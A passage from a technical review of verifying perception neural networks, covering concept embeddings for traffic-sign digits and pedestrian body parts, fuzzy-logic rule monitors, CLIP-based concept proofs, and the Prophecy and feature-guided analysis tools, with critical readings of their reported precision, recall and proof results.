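A classifier trained on 15 classes of German traffic signs, scaled to 48 × 48 pixels, reached an accuracy of 98.2%. Five of the classes were speed limits, and the concepts were the digits on them. The digits didn't need to be outlined by hand, because the signs are so uniform that a digit is always in roughly the same place.

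The embeddings use the output of the third of four convolutional blocks, a grid in which each position holds a list of neuron outputs for one part of the image. Earlier work used one grid position at a time, but one position covers too small a part of the image to identify a digit. For example, the lower halves of "3" and "5" look the same. Schwalbe and Schels therefore used a window of 3 × 4 positions and trained w to recognise windows centred on the digit. They slid the window over the grid and used the results to estimate which area of the image contains the digit.

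They scored this area by intersection over union, which is the overlap between the estimated and the true area divided by the total area the two cover together. Both quantities are summed over all test images before the division, and a perfect match gives 1. The table shows the means of ten runs for the digit "3". "Pretrained" refers to w, not to the traffic-sign classifier, and means that the researchers first trained w on equal numbers of windows with and without the digit.

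| Training objective for w | Pretrained | Not pretrained |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.473 | 0.094 |
| Mean squared error | 0.423 | 0.025 |
| Weighted overlap of digit and background | 0.313 | 0.016 |
| Intersection over union itself | 0.264 | 0.325 |

If the estimated and true areas are equally large, a score of 0.473 means that they share about 64% of their area, and 0.094 means about 17%. A low score can mean that the embedding missed the digit altogether, or that it found the digit but placed it slightly wrong. A square 12 pixels wide that is 3 pixels too far right and 3 too far down scores only 0.39. Such a shift is harmless for a rule that depends only on whether a "3" is present, but the score does not distinguish it from a missed digit.

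All the numbers in the table come from the same layer of the same kind of network. Training alone changed the cross-entropy score from 0.094 to 0.473, so a poor embedding is weak evidence that the network lacks the concept. Likewise, the failed characterizer for vehicles in adjacent lanes is weak evidence that the Audi network lacks that concept.

A solver would need only two weighted sums and their thresholds to represent the condition in the rule "if the sign shows a 3 followed by a 0, the network answers 'speed limit 30'". As with the Audi characterizer, a falsely detected "3" can make the proof fail needlessly, and the proof does not cover signs whose "3" the embedding misses. Each concept added to the condition leaves more signs uncovered. If two embeddings each recognise 90% of their digits and their misses are independent, the proof covers only 81% of the signs that show a 3 followed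 by a 0.

### "Heads and limbs belong to a person"

Schwalbe, Wirth and Schmid (2022), in *Enabling Verification of Deep Neural Networks in Perception Tasks Using Fuzzy Logic*, moved on to pedestrians and to actual rules, mainly "heads and limbs belong to a person". A detector breaks this rule when its inner layers detect an arm or a leg but its output contains no person. This matters on the road because a parked car may hide all but a few of a pedestrian's body parts.

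For a pixel p, the rule is:

- F(p) = BodyPart(p) → PartOfPerson(p)
- BodyPart(p) = Eye(p) or Arm(p) or Wrist(p) or Leg(p) or Ankle(p)
- PartOfPerson(p) = there is a pixel q close to p with Person(q)

The rule allows for nearby pixels because the inner layers have a coarser resolution than the image, so the area marked as "arm" can extend past the edge of the person. In the main experiments, the researchers dropped this allowance to save memory and required p and q to be the same pixel, which simplifies the rule to BodyPart(p) → Person(p).

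Person(p) comes from the detector's ordinary output. Each pixel inside a predicted box gets that box's confidence, and every other pixel gets 0. The detector does not output body parts, so each one needs a concept embedding. At every position of a chosen layer, a small attachment computes w·v plus a constant and squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. It then enlarges the resulting map to the image's size. The detector stays unchanged, and engineers can add more concepts later.

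These numbers are useful as degrees of truth only if a higher number means that the concept is more likely to be present. Ideally, 80% of all pixels with an arm score of 0.8 belong to an arm. Networks' scores often don't match these frequencies, so the researchers calibrated the attachments with a Laplace approximation, which estimates how uncertain the trained weights are and adjusts the scores accordingly. The training objective mattered more. Objectives that give extra weight to rare concept pixels produced badly calibrated scores, while ordinary cross-entropy produced well-calibrated ones, which the Laplace approximation improved only slightly.

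### Degrees of truth

Fuzzy logic keeps the scores and replaces "and", "or" and "if … then" with arithmetic operations. Several choices of operations are possible, and all agree with Boolean logic when every score is 0 or 1. Boolean logic would first convert each score to true or false at a threshold such as 0.5, so it would treat an arm score of 0.49 as 0 and a score of 0.51 the same as 0.99.

The table gives the value of "arm → person" for two pixels. In the first, the arm score a is 0.8 and the person score b is 0.3. The second is a background pixel with a = 0.02 and b = 0.01.

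| Logic | Value of a → b | a = 0.8, b = 0.3 | a = 0.02, b = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Łukasiewicz | min(1, 1 − a + b) | 0.5 | 0.99 |
| Product, strong implication | 1 − a + a·b | 0.44 | 0.98 |
| Gödel, strong implication | max(1 − a, b) | 0.3 | 0.98 |
| Product, residuated implication | min(1, b/a) | 0.375 | 0.5 |
| Boolean, threshold 0.5 | a < 0.5 or b ≥ 0.5 | false | true |

In a strong implication, "if a then b" means "not a, or b". The residuated version in the fourth row depends on the ratio of the scores, so the rule counts as half broken at a pixel where the detector has found almost nothing. This version produced many false alarms in preliminary tests, and the researchers chose the strong implication.

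The degree of violation at a pixel is 1 − F(p). For the first pixel, that is 0.5 in Łukasiewicz logic and 0.56 in product logic, so an alarm threshold of 0.55 would flag the pixel only in product logic. To judge a whole image, the researchers averaged the violations in each 33 × 33 pixel window, about as tall as a typical head in the data, and took the highest average, so a single noisy pixel has little effect.

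### How many missed people the rule revealed

The tests used two published detectors, Mask R-CNN and the smaller EfficientDet D1, and MS COCO, a collection of everyday photographs rather than driving scenes. COCO marks people's joints, and the researchers drew circles and lines through these points to get training areas for the body parts. The concept embeddings reached these intersection-over-union scores, each with the threshold that suited it best:

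| Concept | Mask R-CNN | EfficientDet D1 |
|---|---|---|
| Eye | 0.436 | 0.340 |
| Arm | 0.330 | 0.305 |
| Leg | 0.326 | 0.310 |
| Ankle | 0.210 | 0.142 |
| Wrist | 0.184 | 0.150 |

The body-part scores are all below the best score for the digit "3". The ground-truth areas only approximate each limb, which lowers the scores, but a rule that uses "wrist" clearly relies on a rough estimate of where wrists are.

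An image counted as faulty if the detector missed at least half of the pixels in some 33 × 33 window inside a person's labelled box. For EfficientDet, Schwalbe and colleagues report that the rule can find at least 98% of the faulty images with at least 60% of its alarms justified. With a stricter threshold, at least 95% of the alarms were justified, and the rule found at least 10% of the faulty images.

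How good the first result is depends on how many images were faulty, because a monitor that raises an alarm on every image also finds every fault. The paper gives a share of 27.7% without naming the detector. It also reports the F10 score, which combines the share of faults found with the share of justified alarms and gives the first far more weight. If 27.7% of images are faulty, an alarm on every image has an F10 score of 0.975, which is also the paper's best score for Mask R-CNN with every logic. The best score for EfficientDet is 0.993, again with every logic. If that score also comes from an alarm on every image, between 57% and 60% of EfficientDet's images were faulty, and a monitor with 60% justified alarms would hardly improve on one that always raises an alarm.

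The second result is more useful because 95% is far above any of these base rates. In that result, the monitor rarely raises an alarm but is nearly always right when it does. Across all thresholds, the AUROC was 0.62 to 0.63 for Mask R-CNN and 0.67 to 0.70 for EfficientDet, where 0.5 is chance. The best *TRIM* monitor did about as well, though on a different task. The body-part rule used one sentence of prior knowledge and no training on the detector's errors.

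Fuzzy logic helped mainly when the alarm threshold was untuned. At the default threshold of 0.5, EfficientDet's F1 score, which gives equal weight to the share of faults found and the share of alarms that were justified, rose from 0.421 with Boolean logic to 0.592 with calibrated Łukasiewicz logic. At the best threshold for each logic, the scores were 0.749 and 0.755, respectively.

The researchers also tried the reverse rule, "a person should have a body part", to find boxes that the detector had drawn where there was nobody. Such boxes made up only 1.60% of the predictions for Mask R-CNN and 0.03% for EfficientDet. Even at the best thresholds, the F1 score was at most about 0.25, which means that many alarms were false, many of the wrong boxes were missed, or both.

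To compare the detectors, the researchers averaged the truth values of the first rule over all pixels and images. Mask R-CNN scored between 0.991 and 0.994, depending on the logic, and EfficientDet between 0.975 and 0.988. These scores are less impressive than they look because most pixels show no body part, so the rule holds there automatically. If a detector misses a person whose visible limbs fill 2% of an image, that image can still score 0.98.

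The images with the lowest scores were more informative. EfficientDet missed people whose faces were only slightly hidden. Mask R-CNN drew boxes that were too small when an object in front of a person split the visible body into separate parts. Its inner layers also seemed to confuse features of people with those of animals and puppets. Engineers can act on such findings, for example by adding pictures of partly hidden people to the training data.

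### Scored on images, not proved

The paper's title refers to verification, but the method evaluates the rule on given images, so a new image may break the rule even if every test image satisfies it. Schwalbe and colleagues acknowledge that their approach has the limits of all methods based on test data. They also note that a violation is not necessarily a detection error, and that rules about anatomy contain human bias, which could lead to unfair safety guarantees. For example, a rule that requires every person to have visible legs would treat a wheelchair user with a blanket over their legs as an anomaly.

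One could try to turn the rule into a verification problem, though the researchers did not. The arm score is above 0.5 exactly when the weighted sum behind it is above zero, so "arm present" is a linear inequality. The risk condition would be "arm present, no person reported". But the solver would also need all of the detector from the concept layer to the final boxes, and a description of the values that can occur at the concept layer. The EfficientDet experiment used images of 640 × 640 pixels, and the rule would have to cover every position in them.

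### Concept strengths from an image-text model

Mangal and colleagues used the image-text model CLIP to define concepts, and produced proofs about those concepts for an image classifier with a very simple last part.

The specification language Con_spec has two kinds of basic statement. The first, predict(c), means that the classifier outputs c. The second compares the strengths of two concepts, as in "wheels > ears". Engineers can combine these statements with "and", "or" and "not", which also lets them write rules such as "truck → wheels > ears".

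The language defines "the image contains wheels" as "wheels are stronger than every other concept in a list". If the list held all concepts, an image could never contain both wheels and metal, since each would have to be stronger than the other. The researchers therefore normally compare a concept only with concepts irrelevant to the image.

The strength of a concept is the cosine of the angle between two vectors in CLIP's space, z·q/(|z|·|q|). The vector q is the average of CLIP's vectors for many captions about the concept, such as "a photo of a metallic object". Let v be the 512 neuron outputs just before the classifier's last layer. A map fitted on the training images, z = M·v + d, translates v into CLIP's space.

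A linear solver can handle this rule even though a cosine is not linear, because the rule compares two cosines for the same image and the factor |z| they share cancels. If q1 and q2 are the vectors for wheels and ears, scaled to length 1, then "wheels > ears" means z·q1 > z·q2. Since z is a linear function of v plus a constant, the comparison again defines a hyperplane in the classifier's own layer. This hyperplane serves the same purpose as a concept embedding, but it comes from captions instead of labelled images.

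The last layer of the classifier, a ResNet18, computes ten weighted sums, one per class, without any ReLU. To look for a counterexample to "truck → wheels > ears", the solver therefore needs only linear constraints:

- each of the 512 values in v lies in its permitted range
- the score for "truck" is at least as high as each of the other nine scores
- z = M·v + d
- z·q2 is at least z·q1

If no v satisfies them all, the rule holds for every v within the ranges. Each problem took less than a few seconds.

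Mangal and colleagues used RIVAL10, a set of 26,000 photographs in ten classes such as truck, car, cat and frog, with labels for 18 attributes. An attribute counted as relevant to a class if more than 70% of that class's training images had it. Trucks have six relevant attributes and twelve irrelevant ones. Pairing each relevant attribute with each irrelevant one gives 72 comparisons for trucks and 522 across all ten classes. They tried to prove only comparisons that held for more than 95% of the training images.

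The ranges for v came from recorded images, as in the Audi proofs. The largest box enclosed the values for all images that the classifier assigned to the class, and a second box enclosed only the values for correctly classified images. A third approach grouped the images by similar neuron patterns and drew a box around each group, giving 11 boxes for trucks and 10 for cars. To measure how far a rule can fail, the solver also maximised the amount by which the wrong concept exceeds the right one.

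The violations shrank as the boxes did, but the rules held only in small regions. Every rule held in three of the small boxes, two for trucks and one for cars, because each of these boxes contained a single image. When the researchers applied the method with CLIP itself as the classifier, the solver found a counterexample in every case.

Many of these counterexamples may be combinations of values that no photograph produces. Suppose CLIP's space had only two dimensions, wheels and ears, and the map left the values unchanged. Two truck images with values (0.9, 0.6) and (0.5, 0.2) both satisfy the rule "wheels > ears" by 0.3, but the box around them also contains (0.5, 0.6), which violates the rule. Difference constraints removed such points for the Audi network. In this example, the constraint "wheels exceeds ears by at least 0.3" already implies the rule, so assuming it would make the proof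 circular.

Mangal and colleagues describe their proofs as sound only with respect to the concept map. On test images, the fitted map accounts for about 79% of the variation in CLIP's vectors. Most comparisons that should hold for trucks did hold in most truck images, but those involving the concept "text" often did not. The classifier labelled one photograph of a plane "ship". CLIP classified the photograph correctly, but it classified the vector that the map produced from the classifier's neuron values as a ship. A rule such as "ship → metallic > ears" can hold for this image even though the answer is wrong, because the concepts and the answer come from the same faulty neuron values.

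*Debugging and Runtime Analysis of Neural Networks with VLMs (A Case Study)* (Hu, Gopinath and colleagues, 2025) examines how common such cases are. It shares several authors with the earlier proofs and uses the same data and type of classifier. To locate an error that arises when CLIP recognises the image correctly, the study checks how CLIP classifies the translated vector. It attributes the error to the layers before the 512 values if CLIP misclassifies the vector, and to the last layer if CLIP classifies it correctly. By this test, the earlier layers caused about 40% of ordinary misclassifications and about 90% of those that resulted from deliberate small changes to the image, although the exact shares depend on the quality of the map. A proof that starts at the 512 values cannot detect errors from the earlier layers.

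The same study compares all pairs of concepts for a new image with the patterns typical of correct and incorrect answers. This detected both kinds of error with about 80% accuracy. *CAFD* (2026) also maps a network's inner values into CLIP's space and uses the concepts to detect faults. Both methods test individual images and don't prove anything for a set of inputs.

### Searching for images that break a rule

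In *Attack logics, not outputs*, a position paper from the University of Lübeck, Dankworth and Schwalbe (2025) returned to concept embeddings trained on labelled images. They object that CLIP can confuse terms for things that look similar, such as "circle" and "octagon", and that a method tied to one late layer may miss simple concepts, which can be clearest in earlier layers and fade in later ones. Their embeddings can use a different layer for each concept.

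They propose to search for small changes to an image that make the network break a rule such as "red and octagonal → stop sign". An ordinary attack on a classifier only has to remove the answer "stop sign", and may do so by hiding the colour or the shape. To break the rule, the network must still classify the image as red and octagonal, but not as a stop sign. Every change that breaks the rule also removes the answer, but a change can remove the answer without breaking the rule, so an attack on the rule has no more ways to succeed than an ordinary attack.

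The result of a successful search is a complete image, unlike a solver's counterexample at an inner layer. But the fault may lie in the concept embedding, which may still detect red when the altered sign no longer looks red to a person. Dankworth and Schwalbe expect fooling the embeddings to be generally easier than breaking the network's reasoning.

In *Attack logics, not outputs*, a full study with the same main title, Dankworth, Mächtle and colleagues (2026) ran the search on handwritten digits and German traffic signs with five types of network. They also built a biased set of traffic signs by pasting a small coloured rectangle, different for each class, into the images so that a network could learn the rectangle instead of the sign. They then retrained the networks on the altered images and compared the results with those from retraining on ordinary attacks.

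On the biased signs, a vision transformer's F1 score on the original images was 0.132 before retraining, 0.926 after retraining on ordinary attacks, and 0.939 after retraining on attacks against the rules. For a small residual network, the scores were 0.296, 0.861 and 0.881, but the last two differ by less than the spread between runs. Two other networks showed no difference between the methods. Against ordinary attacks, the transformer scored clearly lower after retraining on attacks against the rules (0.676) than after retraining on ordinary attacks (0.885). Most of the improvement against the false cue came from retraining on altered images of either kind, and the rules added a little.

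Dankworth and colleagues decided against using the share of satisfied rules as their main measure. A network that relies on the coloured rectangle may never detect "red" or "octagonal". The rule's condition is then always false, so the rule is always satisfied and the network gets a perfect score without using the concepts. A tester can expose this by reporting how often the condition was true alongside how often the rule held. In a proof, a solver can check that at least one list of neuron values in the input set satisfies the condition.

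A search that finds no violation does not prove that a rule holds for untested images. Dankworth and Schwalbe suggested in 2025 that one could trace the two sides of each concept's hyperplane through the layers and compute which values can break a rule. This could lead to a proof, but the 2026 study reports only searches.

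## Rules learned from neuron values and then proved: Prophecy and feature-guided analysis

In the work on concepts, an engineer writes a rule and then checks whether the network obeys it. Other work learns rules from the network and then tries to prove them. Gopinath, Converse and colleagues (2019), in *Property Inference for Deep Neural Networks*, recorded a network's neuron outputs for many inputs, searched them for patterns that always came with the same answer, and then tried to prove that a pattern guarantees its answer. Users of their prototype had to edit its code and start the solver by hand. The prototype grew into Prophecy, a program developed at NASA Ames and Carnegie Mellon University. Gopinath, Păsăreanu and Usman (2025), in *Prophecy*, released a complete command-line tool that learns rules, tests them and tries to prove them.

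### What a layer rule states

A layer rule ties a pattern σ of neuron outputs at one inner layer to a property P of the network's output. If v(x) is the list of neuron outputs at that layer for the input x, and F(x) is the network's output, the rule reads:

for every input x, if σ(v(x)) holds, then P(F(x)) holds

In 2019, σ could only specify which neurons are on or off, as in the on/off monitors. The 2025 tool also accepts thresholds, such as "neuron 7 is at most 5.23". Neurons that σ does not include may take any value. P is usually "the network outputs class c".

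As with the Audi network, the rule starts at an inner layer and does not specify which images produce the pattern. But Audi's characterizer was meant to detect a feature an engineer had chosen, a right bend. The learning program picks σ only because σ predicts the output, so σ may not correspond to anything a person would notice in the image.

Gopinath and colleagues also tried patterns that fix every neuron from the first layer up to a chosen layer. Linear inequalities on the inputs describe such a pattern exactly, but few examples fit it. In a digit classifier with ten layers of ten neurons, only one training image fitted a pattern for "9" that fixed all 100 neurons, while 5,333 fitted a pattern for "0" that fixed only six neurons in layer 7.

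### How a decision tree finds a rule

The 2019 work illustrates the method with a network that has two inputs, x1 and x2, and computes:

- n1 = max(0, x1 − x2) and n2 = max(0, x1 + x2) in the first layer
- m1 = max(0, 0.5·n1 − 0.2·n2) and m2 = max(0, −0.5·n1 + 0.1·n2) in the second layer
- the scores y1 = m1 − m2 and y2 = m2 − m1

The network answers "class 1" if y1 is larger than y2. Five inputs serve as training data:

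| Input | n1 | n2 | Class 1? |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, −1) | on | off | yes |
| (1, −1) | on | off | yes |
| (1, 0) | on | on | yes |
| (0, 1) | off | on | no |
| (4, 3) | on | on | no |

A decision tree sorts the examples by one neuron at a time. The only example with n1 off is a "no". Of the four examples with n1 on, the two with n2 off are both "yes", and the two with n2 on have different labels. Prophecy keeps only pure leaves, which are the ends of branches where all examples have the same label. The candidate rule for class 1 is therefore "n1 on and n2 off".

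This rule is easy to prove by hand. If n2 is 0 and n1 is positive, then m1 = 0.5·n1 and m2 = 0. The scores are 0.5·n1 and −0.5·n1, so class 1 has the higher score for every input that fits the pattern.

A pure leaf can also give a false rule. In the table, "n2 off" is pure on its own, so a tree that started with n2 would have stopped there. But the input (−1, 0) turns both neurons off, so both scores are zero and class 1 does not win. A solver would find this input, which is not among the five examples.

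Three numbers measure how useful a rule is. Its support is the number of training examples that fit the pattern, here two. Its precision is the share of fitting examples for which P holds, and its recall is the share of examples with P that fit the pattern, here two out of three. Because Prophecy discards impure leaves, every rule has 100% precision on the training data, so only precision on new data helps to judge a rule.

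### First proofs, on an aircraft network

Gopinath and colleagues proved their first rules on one of the 45 networks for aircraft collision avoidance, which has six inner layers of 50 neurons. They had 384,221 labelled inputs. The decision tree produced a pattern in the fifth layer for "clear of conflict" that matched 109,417 of these inputs.

The solver, a modified Reluplex, could not prove the rule in this form. When a proof fails, the method first strengthens the pattern by adding every neuron of the layer that was on in all supporting examples or off in all of them. If the proof fails again, it fixes the whole layer to the on/off pattern of one example, and if that fails too, it discards the rule. Here the proof succeeded after two strengthening steps, within five minutes, with 48 of the layer's 50 neurons fixed. The support of 109,417 is for the original pattern, and the strengthened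 one may fit fewer inputs.

A proved layer rule can also shorten other proofs. To prove that every input in a set A leads to the output property B, one can show that every input in A produces the pattern σ and that σ guarantees B. The first step involves only the layers up to σ. For one property of the aircraft network, this took 7 minutes instead of 31. For two others, no single pattern fitted all the examples in the input set, so the researchers divided the set into many parts and checked them in parallel. A single proof of one of these properties had timed out after 12 hours. With the set divided, the first group of checks took an hour and the slowest of the rest took 2 hours and 10 minutes, although many processes ran at once.

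The first half of such a proof needs a formula for the input set. A camera network has no such formula, so only the second half, the step from the inner layer to the output, remains possible.

### The proof procedure in the 2025 tool

The current tool uses the solver Marabou. For a class c, it works as follows:

1. Take the rule for c with the highest support and collect all training examples that fit it.
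2. Record the smallest and largest value of every input and of every neuron output at the rule's layer. This gives two boxes around the examples.
3. For each rival class, search both boxes for an input that gives the rival a higher score than c. If there is none, strike the rival off the list.
4. If rivals remain, because the solver found a counterexample or ran out of time, fix the neuron outputs at the layer to those of one supporting example and search again.
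5. If rivals still remain, fix the input to that example as well.

Even if step 3 succeeds, it proves less than the layer rule states. An image can fit σ but fall outside the proof because one pixel or neuron output exceeds its recorded maximum. The result is an assume-guarantee proof, so a monitor in a car would have to check that the pixels and neuron outputs stay within their respective boxes.

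Gopinath and colleagues point out that the procedure always terminates, because the solver cannot find a counterexample in the last round. None can exist there only because that round covers a single training image, which the network has already assigned to c. Running the network once on that image would have given the same information.

Step 4 adds hardly more. The layers after the rule's layer receive only its neuron outputs, so fixing all of these outputs also fixes the network's answer. The result extends to other images only if they produce exactly the same value in every neuron of the layer. "Proved" can therefore mean that the network answers "5" throughout a region around thousands of images, or only for one image. Anyone who uses such a proof needs to know at which step it succeeded.

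### Three rules for digits

Gopinath and colleagues demonstrate the tool on a classifier for handwritten digits with two convolutional layers and two fully connected ones, of 32 and 10 neurons. They print three of the learned rules:

| The rule predicts | Neurons in the layer | Support | Test precision | Test recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a correctly classified "2" | 32 | 917 | 94.66% | 18.44% |
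| a correctly classified "5" | 10 | 4,332 | 100% | 78.18% |
| a misclassified digit | 32 | 54 | 80% | 30% |

Marabou proved the rule for "5" against all nine other digits in 15 seconds, at step 3. For "2", it ruled out the digits 4 to 9 but timed out on 0, 1 and 3. The whole attempt took 20 minutes. It remains unknown whether the boxes contain an image that the network would classify as a 0, a 1 or a 3.

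The successful proof is less impressive than its speed suggests. The rule for "5" applies to a layer of ten neurons at the end of a ten-class network, which is almost certainly the output layer, so the rule constrains the class scores themselves. It requires the score for "5" to exceed 2,202.6 and limits the scores of eight rivals to at most 1,778.3, which already guarantees that "5" outscores those eight. The solver only had to prove that "5" also outscores "9", whose score the rule allows to reach 2,664. The rule for "2" starts one layer earlier and constrains inner neurons, but its proof remained incomplete.

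In both cases, the solver also checks only one of the two conditions the tree learned. The tree was trained to find images that show a 5 and that the network classifies as a 5. The solver can prove that the network answers "5", but it has no formula for what the image really shows. This affects how to interpret the test precision of the rule for "2", where about one in twenty of the test images that fit the pattern were exceptions. Some may be other digits that the network misclassified as a 2, which would be network errors but not violations of the property given to the solver. If the network classified any of them as something other than a 2, the rule is false as a statement about all images, and only a narrower region could have a proof.

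When a proof fails, an engineer can inspect any counterexamples the solver finds or add them to the training data. In the 2019 digit experiments, these counterexamples were images that were close to correctly classified ones and fitted the same pattern, but received a different answer.

### An image-text model

To test whether the method scales, Gopinath and colleagues applied it to CLIP, which they used to classify photographs as cars or trucks. CLIP classified 98.12% of 5,173 photographs correctly. They took 400 photographs that it classified correctly and 97 that it got wrong, recorded 263,168 neuron values from one layer for each, and learned rules for right and wrong answers, but did not attempt to prove them.

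The rule for right answers had a test precision of 66.99% and a recall of 69.00%. The rule for wrong answers had a precision of 36.36% and a recall of 8.16%. These figures do not support the potential that Gopinath and colleagues see in the rules. Together with the support and recall on the training data, the figures imply a test set of 100 correctly and 49 wrongly classified photographs. The first rule then fitted 103 photographs, of which 69, or 67%, were classified correctly. The network classified 67% of the whole test set correctly, so 103 photographs drawn at random would have included about as many right answers. The second rule fitted 11 photographs, of which 4 were classified wrongly, compared with 3 or 4 expected by chance.

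A likely reason is that, with 263,168 neuron values per photograph and only about 350 training photographs, some values will separate the right answers from the wrong ones by accident. The photographs show road vehicles, but they come from the general image collection RIVAL10, not from a car's camera.

### From network answers to features of the scene

Feature-guided analysis uses the same kind of tree to learn rules whose conclusion is a feature of the scene, such as "there is a pedestrian", rather than a property of the network's output. Someone labels images by whether they show the feature, and the tree is trained to predict the label from neuron values. The resulting condition serves the same purpose as Audi's characterizer or a concept embedding, but it consists of separate thresholds on a few neurons rather than a weighted sum over many.

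As with right bends, nobody can write the feature as a formula, so a solver cannot prove such a rule. The only possible evidence for the rule is its precision and recall on test images.

The method dates from 2023. Formica, Gregis and colleagues (2025), in *Feature-Guided Analysis of Neural Networks*, reprint the results of the original study, which had two pilot cases. One of them used road scenes. The researchers trained YOLOv4-Tiny, a small object detector, on nuImages, a collection of 93,000 pictures taken from cars in cities. They learned the rules from 2,000 images and tested them on another 2,000:

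| Feature | Precision, "present" | Recall, "present" | Precision, "absent" | Recall, "absent" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | 70% | 35% | 77% | 22% |
| Moving pedestrian | 72% | 29% | 74% | 29% |
| Vehicle | 91% | 59% | 69% | 31% |
| Parked vehicle | 71% | 20% | 70% | 32% |

Each rule needs only 10 to 29 conditions, although the layer has almost 800,000 neurons. The study's most interesting result is that so few neurons carry any information about pedestrians. The rules are weak evidence of what is on the road. Of the images that fit the rule for "no pedestrian", 23% contain a pedestrian. The 91% for "vehicle" may be little better than chance, because most pictures of city traffic contain a vehicle. If nine out of ten did, a rule that fitted images at random would reach 90%.

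The two pedestrian rules together also leave at least half of all images undecided, whatever share p of the images shows a pedestrian. The "present" rule fits 0.35·p/0.70 = 0.5·p of all images, and the "absent" rule fits 0.22·(1 − p)/0.77 ≈ 0.29·(1 − p).

The other pilot case, from aviation, is TaxiNet, a network that uses a camera image to estimate an aircraft's distance from the runway centre line and its angle to it. The study used 450 hand-labelled images. Over twelve rules, precision averaged 76.65% and recall 61.88%, with a very wide spread. The rule for "centre line present" had 93% precision and 100% recall. The rule for "centre line absent" had 100% precision but only 12% recall. A monitor that used this rule to reject images without a centre line would therefore accept 88% of them, even though these images give a network that follows the line the least information.

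Prophecy can also learn rules that predict when TaxiNet is wrong, without using a named feature. *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (2023) counts an answer as valid if it is within 1 metre and 5 degrees of the truth. Prophecy learned rules for invalid answers from 5,554 images. Used as a filter on a set of 11,108 images, these rules discarded 1,983, or 18%. An aircraft on the ground can wait for the next usable image, but a car at motorway speed would need another source of information whenever the filter discards an image.

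### The replication of November 2025

Formica and colleagues tried to repeat the 2023 study but could not. The TaxiNet data belong to Boeing. The road-scene images are public, but the original researchers had not released the retrained detector, its training settings, their selection of 4,000 images or the code. Formica and colleagues wrote their own version of the method and tried it on two other collections, one of 70,000 handwritten digits and one of 442,398 small sections of microscope images showing three types of lymphoma, a cancer of the lymphatic system. For each feature, they kept the rule that covered the most training images.

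| Data | Average test precision | Average test recall |
|---|---|---|
| Runway images (2023) | 76.65% | 61.88% |
| Road scenes (2023) | 74.25% | 32.13% |
| Digits (2025) | 99.63% | 60.30% |
| Lymphoma (2025) | 99.37% | 46.08% |

Formica and colleagues conclude that the method is more precise than earlier results suggested, and that this supports its use where precision matters most, as in safety-critical systems. But the features in their replication were much easier than those used in 2023. The 2023 detector had never learned to output whether a pedestrian is moving, while the replication used classes that its networks had learned to output, such as "digit 5", or groups of those classes, such as "1, 4 or 7".

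For digits, one of the layers searched holds the ten class scores. At least eight of the fourteen best rules come from this layer, and the one for "digit 1" begins by requiring the score for 1 to exceed 4.34. We learn little from such a rule except that the network is confident in its answer. The lymphoma labels have a similar problem, because Formica and colleagues kept only image sections that a network of the same kind had classified with a score above 95%, and used that network's answers as the correct labels. A precision of 99% under these conditions doesn't show that rules for pedestrians would do better than the 70% to 77% measured in 2023.

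The findings on recall are more useful to a car maker. Across three digit networks, precision stayed between 99.55% and 99.84%, while average recall was 60.30%, 76.41% and 82.26%. Training one network design on different parts of the data gave recall of 74.90% to 85.36% for digits and 67.43% to 90.06% for lymphoma. Recall measured on one version of a network is therefore a poor guide to recall on the next, so the engineer has to learn and test the rules again after every retraining.

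Human judgments of similarity are a poor guide to which features a few neurons can capture. For the best digit network, a rule for "1 or 6" reached a recall of 93.82%, compared with 87.78% for "6 or 9", although 6 and 9 look more alike.

### Combining rules

A tree usually has several pure leaves for the same feature, but the original method uses only the largest. *Ensembles-based Feature Guided Analysis* (Formica, Zanenga and colleagues, 2026) combines the rules from several leaves and counts an image as showing the feature if it fits any of them. Each image ends up in exactly one leaf, so no image fits two rules, and the combined recall is the sum of the individual recalls.

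With the ten best rules per feature, average test recall for digits rose from 59.55% to 85.31%, and precision fell from 99.72% to 98.83%. For one of the lymphoma networks, recall rose from 53.86% to 84.68%, and precision fell from 99.59% to 98.91%. The share of wrong matches for digits roughly quadrupled, from 0.28% to 1.17%, though Formica and colleagues call the loss of precision negligible.

Combined rules are also long. Reaching a recall of 95% on the digit training images required increasing the average number of conditions from about 20 to about 780. People cannot read a rule of that length as an explanation of the network's behaviour, although a computer can still check it quickly. The study used no road scenes and contains no formal proofs.

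The paper's formula for a combined rule is unsuitable for a proof because it joins the individual rules with "or", as in "pattern 1 implies the feature, or pattern 2 implies the feature". This statement is false only if an image fits both patterns without showing the feature. No image fits both, so the statement is true for any network and any feature, and a solver would confirm it immediately. The intended meaning is that each pattern implies the feature, which requires joining the rules with "and". If the conclusion is a property of the output, each rule needs a separate proof, so ten rules take ten times as many queries as one.

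### What low recall means in a car

Suppose an engineer wants to prove that a driving network brakes when a pedestrian is moving ahead, and uses the 2023 rule for moving pedestrians as the condition. The rule's recall, α/(α + γ) in the Audi example, is then the share of images with moving pedestrians that the proof covers. Since recall is 29%, even a successful proof would leave out 71% of these images. As before, low precision can at worst make the proof fail.

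If the car instead uses a rule to decide when to trust the network, low recall reduces availability rather than safety. With a proved rule for "2" like the one above, a system would accept the network's answer for about 18% of 2s and need another way to handle the rest. If the rule isn't proved, its precision determines how often the accepted answers are wrong. Gopinath and colleagues used such rules in 2019 to save computing time, skipping the later layers of a digit classifier whenever an image fitted a rule that had been at least 98% accurate on validation images. Inference took 22% less time, but errors rose from 0.57% to 0.97% of images.

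Recall is the share of problems that an alarm rule catches. The digit rule for misclassified images caught 30% of them, and the runway rule for a missing centre line caught 12% of cases. A safety case could cite such an alarm as one measure among several, but not as the reason an undetected error is unlikely.

None of these studies proves a rule about a road scene. A proof would have to establish something about the detector's output, such as that it reports a pedestrian whenever a certain pattern occurs, and describe the values that almost 800,000 neurons can take together. Marabou timed out on three of nine queries for a digit classifier whose rule started at a layer of only 32 neurons. To prove a rule for a road network, an engineer would need a small layer near the output, as in the Audi work, and would first have to check whether any rule at that layer has useful recall.

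## Proofs from the camera image to the output

The Audi proof starts at an inner layer, so it needs a region recorded from earlier drives, a monitor that checks it, and a characterizer that recognises right bends. A solver that could handle every layer could start from the pixels instead. It would use the weights to compute the range of every inner neuron for any set of images an engineer can specify, so the proof would need no recorded region and no monitor for it. Solvers can now do this for networks with millions of weights, but mostly for very small changes to a single photograph.

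### Straight lines in place of ReLU

The fastest verifiers do not begin with an exact encoding of each ReLU. Suppose a neuron's weighted sum z lies between l and u, where l is negative and u positive. Its output n = max(0, z) then lies between two straight lines:

α·z ≤ n ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

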